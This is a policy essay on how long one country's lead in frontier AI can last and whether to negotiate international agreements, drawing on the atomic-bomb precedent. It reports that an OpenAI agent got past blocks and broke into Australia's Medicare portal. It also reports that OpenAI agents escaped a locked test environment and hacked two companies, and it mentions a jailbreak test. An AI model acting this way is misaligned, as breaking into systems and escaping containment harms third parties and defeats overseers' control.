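# International agreements on frontier AI and how long one country's lead can last

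## What a national lead in frontier AI is, and why agreements are proposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies in the United States make most of these models, followed by companies in China. Because a model built in one country can cause harm in another, governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed international agreements on how developers should build, test and release such models. The proposals range from an emergency hotline between two governments to a treaty that would stop development. Much of the case for them is based on the concern that one country's lead may not last. The leading country can regulate its own companies, but companies abroad may later build equally capable models that the leader's laws may not cover.

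### Inputs and builders

Building a frontier model takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute means the computing work of training or running a model, and also the chips that do it. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of this capacity, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

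Algorithms are the methods developers use to design and train a model. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, and better data can too. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks because its developers carefully pruned and curated their training data. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) than Grok 4. Those benchmarks don't measure everything a model can do, but the example suggests that size alone is not a reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, projects that developers will run out of human-written text between 2026 and 2032 under certain assumptions. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, though the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

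Few countries combine all four inputs. Of the "notable" models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, American institutions helped develop 50, Chinese ones 30 and South Korean ones 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and includes some for their historical interest or many citations, so the list is not limited to frontier models. Companies made over 90% of the models, including 19 by OpenAI, 12 by Google and 11 by the Chinese firm Alibaba.

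### A lead as a length of time

A country's lead in frontier AI is the time, usually measured in months, between when it reaches a level of capability and when a follower reaches the same level. The same interval is also called the follower's lag. Observers can measure the lead at a given level only once the follower reaches it, so any figure for the leader's newest model is a forecast. Companies also run models that they have not released, so comparing public models can miss part of the gap.

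Converting a gap in test scores into a lead in time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. In March 2026 the best American model, from Anthropic, was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Stanford HAI (2026). That gap equals a lead of under three months if the best scores rise by 1% a month, or nine months if they rise by 0.3% a month. Estimates of the lag in months vary with the method.

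A country can also lead in investment. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, The Next Web (2026) reported. These figures leave out state funds, which matter more in China. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Money and chips can lengthen a lead in capability, but the small gap in scores suggests that the lead does not grow in proportion to them. The country that builds the best models does not necessarily use them most, because firms anywhere can rent access to a model built abroad, and factories need machines as well as models. China, which ranks second in notable models, installs more industrial robots than the United States.

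For agreements, the relevant measure of a lead is its length in months, because that determines how long the leader's rules could cover everyone able to build a model of a given capability.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, in this case on the open internet. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. There it found that it could use the public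 page for requesting reports to send commands to the server, without an account or password. It opened internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had run into blocks and found a way around them, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The damage was slight, since the portal held only aggregate figures on health care. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

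The delay troubled the Australian government more. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. It emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

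No rule required OpenAI to write, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the choice was theirs, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government has since promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, in a bill planned for 2027. It is also taking part in work on common international standards for reporting incidents, according to the *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) for a review of the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that in a separate case, after OpenAI agents targeted a German wiki, the company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events.

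The Medicare case is good evidence that harm crosses borders and that the affected state may learn of it late. It is weaker evidence for a treaty, because the developer was American and an American law requiring companies to warn foreign victims could have prevented most of the delay. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Using the case to argue for an agreement among states requires the further assumption that developers outside the United States will come to run equally capable agents.

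### The argument for agreement

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Harms from frontier AI cross borders.
2. A country's rules bind only the developers within its reach.
3. Developers elsewhere later gain the same capability.
4. So one country's rules, by themselves, protect only for the length of its lead.
5. So protection that outlasts the lead requires bringing in other states.
6. The leader's bargaining power is greatest before the lead is gone.

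Conclusion: the leader should seek an agreement while it is still ahead.

The second premise is true but imprecise, because a government's reach extends past its borders. It can set conditions on foreign firms that want to sell to its citizens. It can also impose export controls, which are legal limits on selling or providing chips, chipmaking tools, computing services or models abroad. These controls slow foreign developers without their consent, though they do not make anyone's models safe. A government may also not use the reach it has at home. Most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees of more than 30 countries. Part of the argument is therefore about rules that the leading country has not yet made.

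Premise 3 concerns diffusion, the spread of a capability by any route from those who first had it to others. Followers can work out the methods for themselves, read them in papers, hire people who know them or steal them. They can also start from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained weights so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Another route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of its capability at lower cost. It is hard to tell these routes apart from outside, as happened with R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI claimed, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek had distilled one of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought R1 was roughly what ordinary catching up would produce. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation,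 Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) recounts both claims and adds that OpenAI had by then announced a stronger model, o3. A follower can therefore match a leader's earlier model and still be behind.

This matters for step 4, which assumes that the danger depends on the level of capability, not on the gap between leader and follower. Suppose a model can find holes in hospital software. A follower's model with the same ability would be dangerous next year if the holes were still open, but much less so if hospitals had used the leader's model to close them. For some harms, then, the lead gives people time to prepare, and that protection can last after a rival catches up.

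Goldstein and Salib's reasoning counts against premise 6. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at mile zero, may reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call the race off. If a country wins with probability *p*, and winning, losing and the status quo are worth *W*, *L* and *S*, racing beats a truce only when *pW + (1 − p)L > S*. With the status quo at 0, winning at 1 and losing at −4, the country should race only if its chance of winning is above 80%. Countries at parity fall well short of that. A country far ahead may exceed it, so the leader has the least reason to bargain when its bargaining position is strongest.

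The problem gets worse if leads have momentum, so that each further step ahead is worth more than the last. Momentum could come from AI research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Goldstein and Salib accept that racing harder is then rational for whoever is winning, but respond that the next step is still worth little when the race is nearly tied. Much of the policy dispute depends on how long leads last and whether they have momentum, which are both questions of fact.

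### Which step each view disputes

People who want to keep the lead doubt, first, that other countries will catch up soon enough to matter (premise 3). Export controls might slow rivals while research feedback speeds up the leader. On this view, the leader should bargain later, if at all, when it is further ahead, which also contradicts premise 6.

Those who want the leading country to negotiate while it is ahead accept all six steps. They have difficulty explaining why a leader would give up an advantage it still has, and why a follower that expects to catch up would sign before it does.

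Supporters of a treaty that pauses or halts development think step 4 too hopeful. What they fear most is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, and they expect that its own makers may be unable to control it. If they are right, rules that let the leader's companies go on towards it protect nobody, even while the lead lasts. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase in an American official text need not mean this.)

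Advocates of deterrence or adaptation reject step 5. A state might hold a rival back without a signed agreement, by threatening to sabotage its data centres or retaliate in some other way. Or it might work on software repair, disease surveillance and other defences, so that a capability does less damage when it spreads.

The remaining view is that many states should make the rules. Its supporters object to premise 6 and its focus on the leader's bargaining power. A bargain between the United States and China would leave out countries such as Australia, which bear some of the harm. It would also leave out most middle powers, states with diplomatic or industrial weight that do not lead in frontier AI, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, France or Brazil. Some middle powers have bargaining power of their own, through their markets or their place in the chip supply chain.

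### Treaties, political commitments and confidence-building measures

"Bringing in other states" can mean several things in law. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whatever its title. A party that breaks it violates international law, although there may be no court with power to hear the case. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which makes it slow to conclude. Goldstein and Salib's precedent is New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia each accepted a ceiling of 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads. It provided for verification, in which each party checks the other's compliance instead of relying on its word, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Although the treaty was legally binding, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during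 its war in Ukraine.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that creates no legal duty. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, for example, the United States, China and more than two dozen other governments acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI and agreed to work together on them. Governments can agree on such a text in weeks and abandon it just as quickly, damaging only their reputations.

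A confidence-building measure is a step that makes a state's conduct easier for other states to interpret, so that they are less likely to mistake an accident or an exercise for an attack. It can be part of a treaty or a political commitment, and it need not limit what anyone builds. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was not a treaty, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. For AI, the closest equivalent is an incident channel, a direct line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Medicare breach illustrates the need, because OpenAI told Australia nothing about it for nearly twelve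 weeks.

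## The case for keeping the lead first

People who want to keep the lead can accept a hotline between governments. They object to agreements that would make the leading country lose its advantage, because they think most other goals, including safety, depend on keeping the lead. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out this argument in detail in its policy paper *2028* (2026).

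### From chips to bargaining power

The argument starts with compute, because a government can keep chips from a rival more easily than ideas, data or people. Anthropic concedes that Chinese developers have talented researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity. But they lack advanced chips, which come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

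A shortage of chips might instead push Chinese engineers to find methods that need less compute. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers run many experiments, and that AI models will increasingly do this research. An advantage in chips would then become an advantage in algorithms, and the lead would reinforce itself. The link between chips and algorithms is weaker than this argument implies, at least for followers. The small model OLMo 3.1 Think is evidence that a developer may need far fewer chips to match an existing capability than the leader needed to reach it.

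A wide lead also gives a developer time for safety work. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a dangerous model safe to release. If it has an 18-month lead, it can do the work and still be a year ahead, but if its lead is only three months, it ends up three months behind a rival that skips the work. Governments may also hesitate to regulate if they fear falling behind.

Anthropic also argues that the developers trailing the leader are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This result covers only one technique and one older Chinese model, but it is relevant to misuse, especially since Chinese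 developers often publish their models' weights.

The last two steps are political. A country far ahead has more to offer a rival and more to withhold, so Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. It also expects that the political system where the best models are built will shape the rules for everyone. It mainly fears automated repression. Dictatorships have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and AI could remove that limit. Anthropic points to China's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. This is good evidence of how the Chinese government uses AI, but weaker evidence that the lead matters, because China built that system without leading in frontier models.

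### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's conduct shows how a small lead can weaken restraint. In 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old version committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it believed it did not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

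Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem, in which each party does worse by acting well alone. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated the steps it will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also made some commitments that apply only where it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

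In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed competition, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by someone who had pushed for it, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that the company was responsible for the impression of a firmer promise. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word.

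The episode supports the claim that restraint is easier with a wide lead. But that lead is one company's lead over all its competitors, and several of the closest are American. If the United States were two years ahead of China, Anthropic could still be only weeks ahead of OpenAI or Google. A national lead gives time for safety work only if something makes the leading country's companies use the time for it.

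In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing of the largest models by independent examiners, similar to American aviation safety regulation. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

### Two scenarios for 2028

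Anthropic illustrates the choice with two imagined versions of 2028, the year by which it expects AI to transform economies and military power.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| **Best models** | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| **Chips** | Enforcement increasingly frustrates smuggling and the use of foreign data centres | Chinese firms obtain American chips under licence, by smuggling and through data centres abroad |
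| **World market** | Most of the world runs on American AI, and China sells to a narrow group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries, because they are cheap and good enough |
| **Cybersecurity** | Democracies use AI to shut Chinese hackers out of their networks | Chinese military hackers get into more infrastructure in most countries |

The two scenarios differ in three American policies. In the first, the government closes the gaps in its export controls, stops Chinese firms from distilling American models without permission, and promotes American AI at home and abroad. In the second, it leaves the gaps open or loosens the controls. Both scenarios are based on the assumption that such controls can decide the outcome, but how well they work is a separate question.

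The second scenario looks much like 2026. Anthropic estimates, with some uncertainty, that the American lead is now "at least several months", so the gap between the best models would barely change. The danger comes from stronger models on both sides and wider use of Chinese models. The scenario is plausible because it needs no Chinese breakthrough.

China's decisions hardly affect the outcome in either scenario. China does not respond to tighter controls by cutting off supplies of its own, and the two governments do not agree in either scenario to limit what they build. In the first scenario, China does not match a new American model of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. So even if Anthropic's policy succeeds, each dangerous capability still reaches China within about two years. The policy gives other countries more time to prepare, but it does not remove the need to decide what happens when a capability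 spreads.

### The lead as a goal and as a means

Supporters of a long lead want it for different reasons. For the Trump administration, leading is the goal. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that winning the AI race required "a comprehensive victory," in which the United States makes the best technology, makes its systems the global default, and secures the supply chains they depend on. None of these aims has a natural stopping point at which the United States would turn to negotiation.

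Amodei treats the lead partly as a means to a wider agreement. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, and refuse to use AI for repression. The coalition would then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join. If some governments refused, the coalition would still be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

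This agreement would grow by admitting new members. A country that joined late would have to accept standards that others had written, rather than bargain over them as it could in a treaty negotiation. Joining would require a large concession from China, which would have to give up forms of surveillance that its government already uses.

Anthropic's *2028* is somewhere between the two positions. It supports talks with Chinese experts on safety and expects a wide lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. But it also describes a contest without a finish line, and it names neither the size of lead at which the United States should start to bargain nor what it should ask for. The omission matters because, as Goldstein and Salib's race example suggests, a country far ahead has the least reason to stop. A leader that always prefers another six months will never reach the talks that were supposed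 to justify the lead. (Amodei himself called for pacing the frontier in September 2026.)

### The San Francisco Declaration

Governments have begun to build part of such a coalition. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after its June 2026 summit. On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, citing the Financial Times, names nine governments: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The official announcement, which Tulsa Today reprints in *Secure Foundations* (2026), includes Singapore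 as a tenth.

The signatories declare that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technology includes goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks. The signatories also plan working groups, with five proposed topics that include supply chains and security.

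The declaration is a political commitment with no penalties or inspections, and it does not mention China. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the signatories agreed to build a joint list of technologies to protect against Chinese influence. The published text defines the categories but lists no products, so any such list is still to come.

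The declaration is narrower than Amodei's plan and covers little beyond the supply chain. It sets no rules for testing models and does not require members to reject AI-powered repression. It is also not limited to democracies, since its members include the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Keeping allies together may be harder than getting them to sign agreements. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Yet in early December the Netherlands and France strongly opposed the MATCH Act, an American bill that Amodei supports. The bill would further restrict what ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are needed to make advanced chips, can sell and service in China, IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026)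 reports. At a Paris summit, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She concluded that Europe should invest where its dependence was riskiest. The United States can therefore rely on allied control of compute only while allies accept the lost sales.

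### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds in kind, the first sees this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. The problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive tools from offensive ones.

Frontier AI fits that description. Anthropic says that access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. It also says that China could have used such a model to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said that China was still sharpening swords while the other side's new model was like a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Amodei suggests that a country three years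 behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Pax Silica has met the same reaction. The State Department said at its launch that the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. When asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

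Goldstein and Salib's inequality shows how exclusion could encourage a race. In the earlier example, the status quo is worth 0, and a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 80%. If exclusion lowers the value of the status quo to −2 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 40%. Chip controls also lower China's chance of winning, so they discourage racing only if they push that chance below the new threshold. The values are illustrative, but they show that the same policy can reduce a rival's chance of winning while giving it more reason to race.

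Supporters of keeping the lead reply that China would race even if the United States held back, so restraint would achieve little. Beijing started its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the export controls, and its military strategists already see AI as a way to overtake the United States. This timing shows that the controls did not start China's effort, but not whether they intensified it.

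Another reply is that a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, because both sides cut corners, while a large American advantage would deter aggression. This is persuasive if the trailing country accepts being behind. But if Chinese leaders think the American lead is about to become permanent, they have a reason to act before then, perhaps by sabotage. Amodei's offer of membership is meant to give them a better option, but the present Chinese government is unlikely to accept its condition on repression.

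### Whose interests the controls serve

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Fewer chips for Chinese developers, penalties for distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad would all help its business, which investors valued at $965 billion in its Series H funding round. A critic can reasonably suspect that commercial interest shaped the security argument.

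Anthropic's best reply is that some of its evidence comes from people with different interests. Executives at leading Chinese developers have said that a chip shortage is a main constraint and that export controls are its cause. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge". Amodei can also point to his support for binding rules on Anthropic's own models, which a company seeking only protection from rivals would have less reason to want. Such rules could still suit a large company that can afford the testing, so his support reduces the suspicion of self-interest without removing it.

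Anthropic also questions the other side's motives, observing that those in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy. If their motives are a reason to discount their claims, Anthropic's motives are a reason to look for outside evidence for its own, particularly about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation and whether tighter controls would produce the 12 to 24 month lead it predicts.

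## The case for negotiating while ahead

Anthropic's *2028* recommends widening the lead first and bargaining later. Others want the leading country to start bargaining now. It would limit its own developers, and in return the trailing country would accept limits that still bind it after it catches up.

### What a lead of 12 months or 3 months can buy

Suppose country A is ahead of country B, both advance at the same speed, and A has just built a model with a dangerous capability. A's engineers need nine months to develop good safeguards. If B secretly broke an agreement, A would take four months to find out.

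| | A is 12 months ahead | A is 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Longest halt A can make alone without falling behind** | 12 months, enough to finish the safeguards | 3 months, a third of the time it needs |
| **Time B saves if A shares the model** | 12 months | 3 months |
| **A's position if B breaks a joint halt from the first day and A finds out after four months** | 8 months ahead | 1 month behind |
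| **What A can ask for** | Testing and inspections that B accepts before it has the capability | A halt by both at once, with inspections working from the first day |

With a 12-month lead, A can also make concessions in stages. For example, it could pause for three months in exchange for B letting inspectors into its data centres. If B then refuses to go further, A is still nine months ahead. With a 3-month lead, one such pause would use up the whole lead, so A needs much better inspections before it can risk a deal.

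A longer lead gives A more to concede in a deal, but it does not make A want to concede it. If both countries value a month of lead equally, A loses as much by halting its own development as B gains. The deal is worth making only if it also prevents something both countries fear, such as an accident or a war, and A must value avoiding that danger more than the months of lead it gives up.

Another difficulty is which side gives something up first. A gives something up as soon as it halts, but B is promising limits on models it cannot yet build, so A will not know for a year whether B will keep its main promise. A could instead insist that B open its sites first, and keep its own advantage until the inspections work, but then B takes the risk. The United States chose this second order in 1946, when it offered to give up the atomic bomb.

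### How long the atomic monopoly would last

American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last before they had tested an atomic bomb. On 30 September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science administrators who oversaw the bomb project, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that any nation with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years. He had a low opinion of Soviet industry, and the United States and Britain were buying up the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore.

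A committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, agreed with the shorter estimate. The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 estimated that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years, but would need eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. A lead in AI is measured in roughly the first way, which does not count the progress the leader makes while others catch up.

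Franck's committee did not expect secrecy or control of uranium to prevent an arms race. It wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, because using it on Japan without warning would destroy the trust that an agreement required. It also thought that a written promise would be worthless without effective controls, and suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking what happened to it.

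### Stimson's offer and the Baruch Plan

On 11 September 1945, five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stimson sent President Truman a memorandum on how to approach the Soviet Union. He guessed that Moscow would have the bomb in four to 20 years. The exact date mattered less to him than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner by then.

Stimson proposed that the United States stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. He suggested that it might also put its existing bombs under seal if all three governments promised never to use one without the others' consent. He warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious. He also wanted the offer to come from Washington, with British support, because he thought Moscow would not take seriously a scheme put forward by a large group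 of mostly small states.

The cabinet was divided when it discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and Truman never made the offer. In November he joined Britain and Canada in proposing a United Nations commission instead.

The American plan for that commission began as the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal led its technical advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plants could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what the operators intended. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should control uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any country found running such a plant would then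 be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects national plants but does not own them.)

The authority would spread its plants among countries so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its own soil. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs at first.

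Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a stricter version to the commission on 14 June 1946. He added punishment for violators and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and the veto would stay. The two sides never settled this difference. On 1 July, while they were still talking, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved the American approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.

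The Soviet Union had practical reasons to refuse. Baruch asked it to open its territory and give up its own bomb project, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor five days before the commission's vote.

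The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after the first American test, almost exactly when Bush and Conant had predicted. As late as July 1949, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviets the American design, and Soviet miners had found enough uranium in Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

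### What the nuclear precedent supports

The history is good evidence that a lead can be short even when the leader guards its methods and tries to control the main raw material. It is weaker evidence that a leader gets better terms by negotiating early, because the United States made a detailed offer while it had a complete monopoly, and the offer failed.

Stimson's version might have done better because it asked both sides to stop at the same time, but nobody tried it. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever Washington did. The monopoly may also have given the United States less bargaining power than it seemed to, since the country had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe.

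The comparison with AI fails in several ways, which don't all support the same conclusion. Four years gave a UN commission time to negotiate, deadlock and try again, whereas the American lead in AI is probably measured in months. Truman's government owned every bomb and plant, but an American president who offered to slow AI today would first need power over several private companies. A bomb either explodes or doesn't, while AI models improve gradually, so two governments could argue for months over whether a model had crossed a line.

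AI also differs from the bomb in other ways that favour a deal. A developer could lose control of its own AI, whereas a bomb was no danger to its owner until someone else had one. Advanced chips are also much harder to replace than uranium ore, which the Soviet Union found by prospecting. China still depends partly on American chips, so the United States can offer to sell it chips as well as to give up some of its own advantage.

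### Arguments for a bargain with China

Goldstein and Salib, who favour a truce when the race is close, propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory with a chief executive from each country, equal control and profits split equally through taxes. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the best models at the same time, and neither would need to fear a sudden leap by the other. Like the proposed Acheson-Lilienthal authority, it would rely on shared ownership to reduce the need for inspection. The two countries would still have to check that nobody was secretly building a better model, but Goldstein and Salib expect that doing so would require an industrial site too large to hide, and that lesser models would need much less scrutiny.

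A leader that is far ahead gains little from this plan, because equal access would end its lead. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give such a leader a different reason to bargain in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They accept the assumption of the project's supporters that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes the race dangerous. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack first. A hurried developer might lose control of its system. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

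The winner of a race could also lose control of its AI, which changes the earlier calculation of when to race. The values are the same as before (1 for winning, −4 for losing and 0 for the status quo), but now assume that a winner has a 25% chance of losing control and that this is as bad as losing the race. The value of winning becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) = −0.25, so even a country certain to win should prefer a truce. With these values, the same is true whenever the risk of losing control is above 20%.

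Katzke and Futerman call the AI race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but races if it doubts that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their conclusion depends on leaders believing that the risk is large, and a government that puts it at 2% would still race if it were far ahead.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

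Many people who build frontier models now take the risk seriously. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei was among the 1,134 people who signed it that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

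The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the results could outpace people's ability to understand or control them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the text in his newsletter. In the central passage, the signatories say that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing the whole frontier. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that they ask the US government to support an international effort to build such tools.

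Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, makes clear that, despite that headline, the workers are asking for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary. The leader gives up almost nothing by preparing to check an agreement, because the preparation does not slow anybody's research. Preparing early also addresses the problem with a short lead in the example, where A could not risk a deal unless inspections worked from the first day. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that governments that wait until they need such tools will have to use much worse ones or fail to coordinate at all. But the letter does not specify what each country should give up.

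### Amodei's three steps

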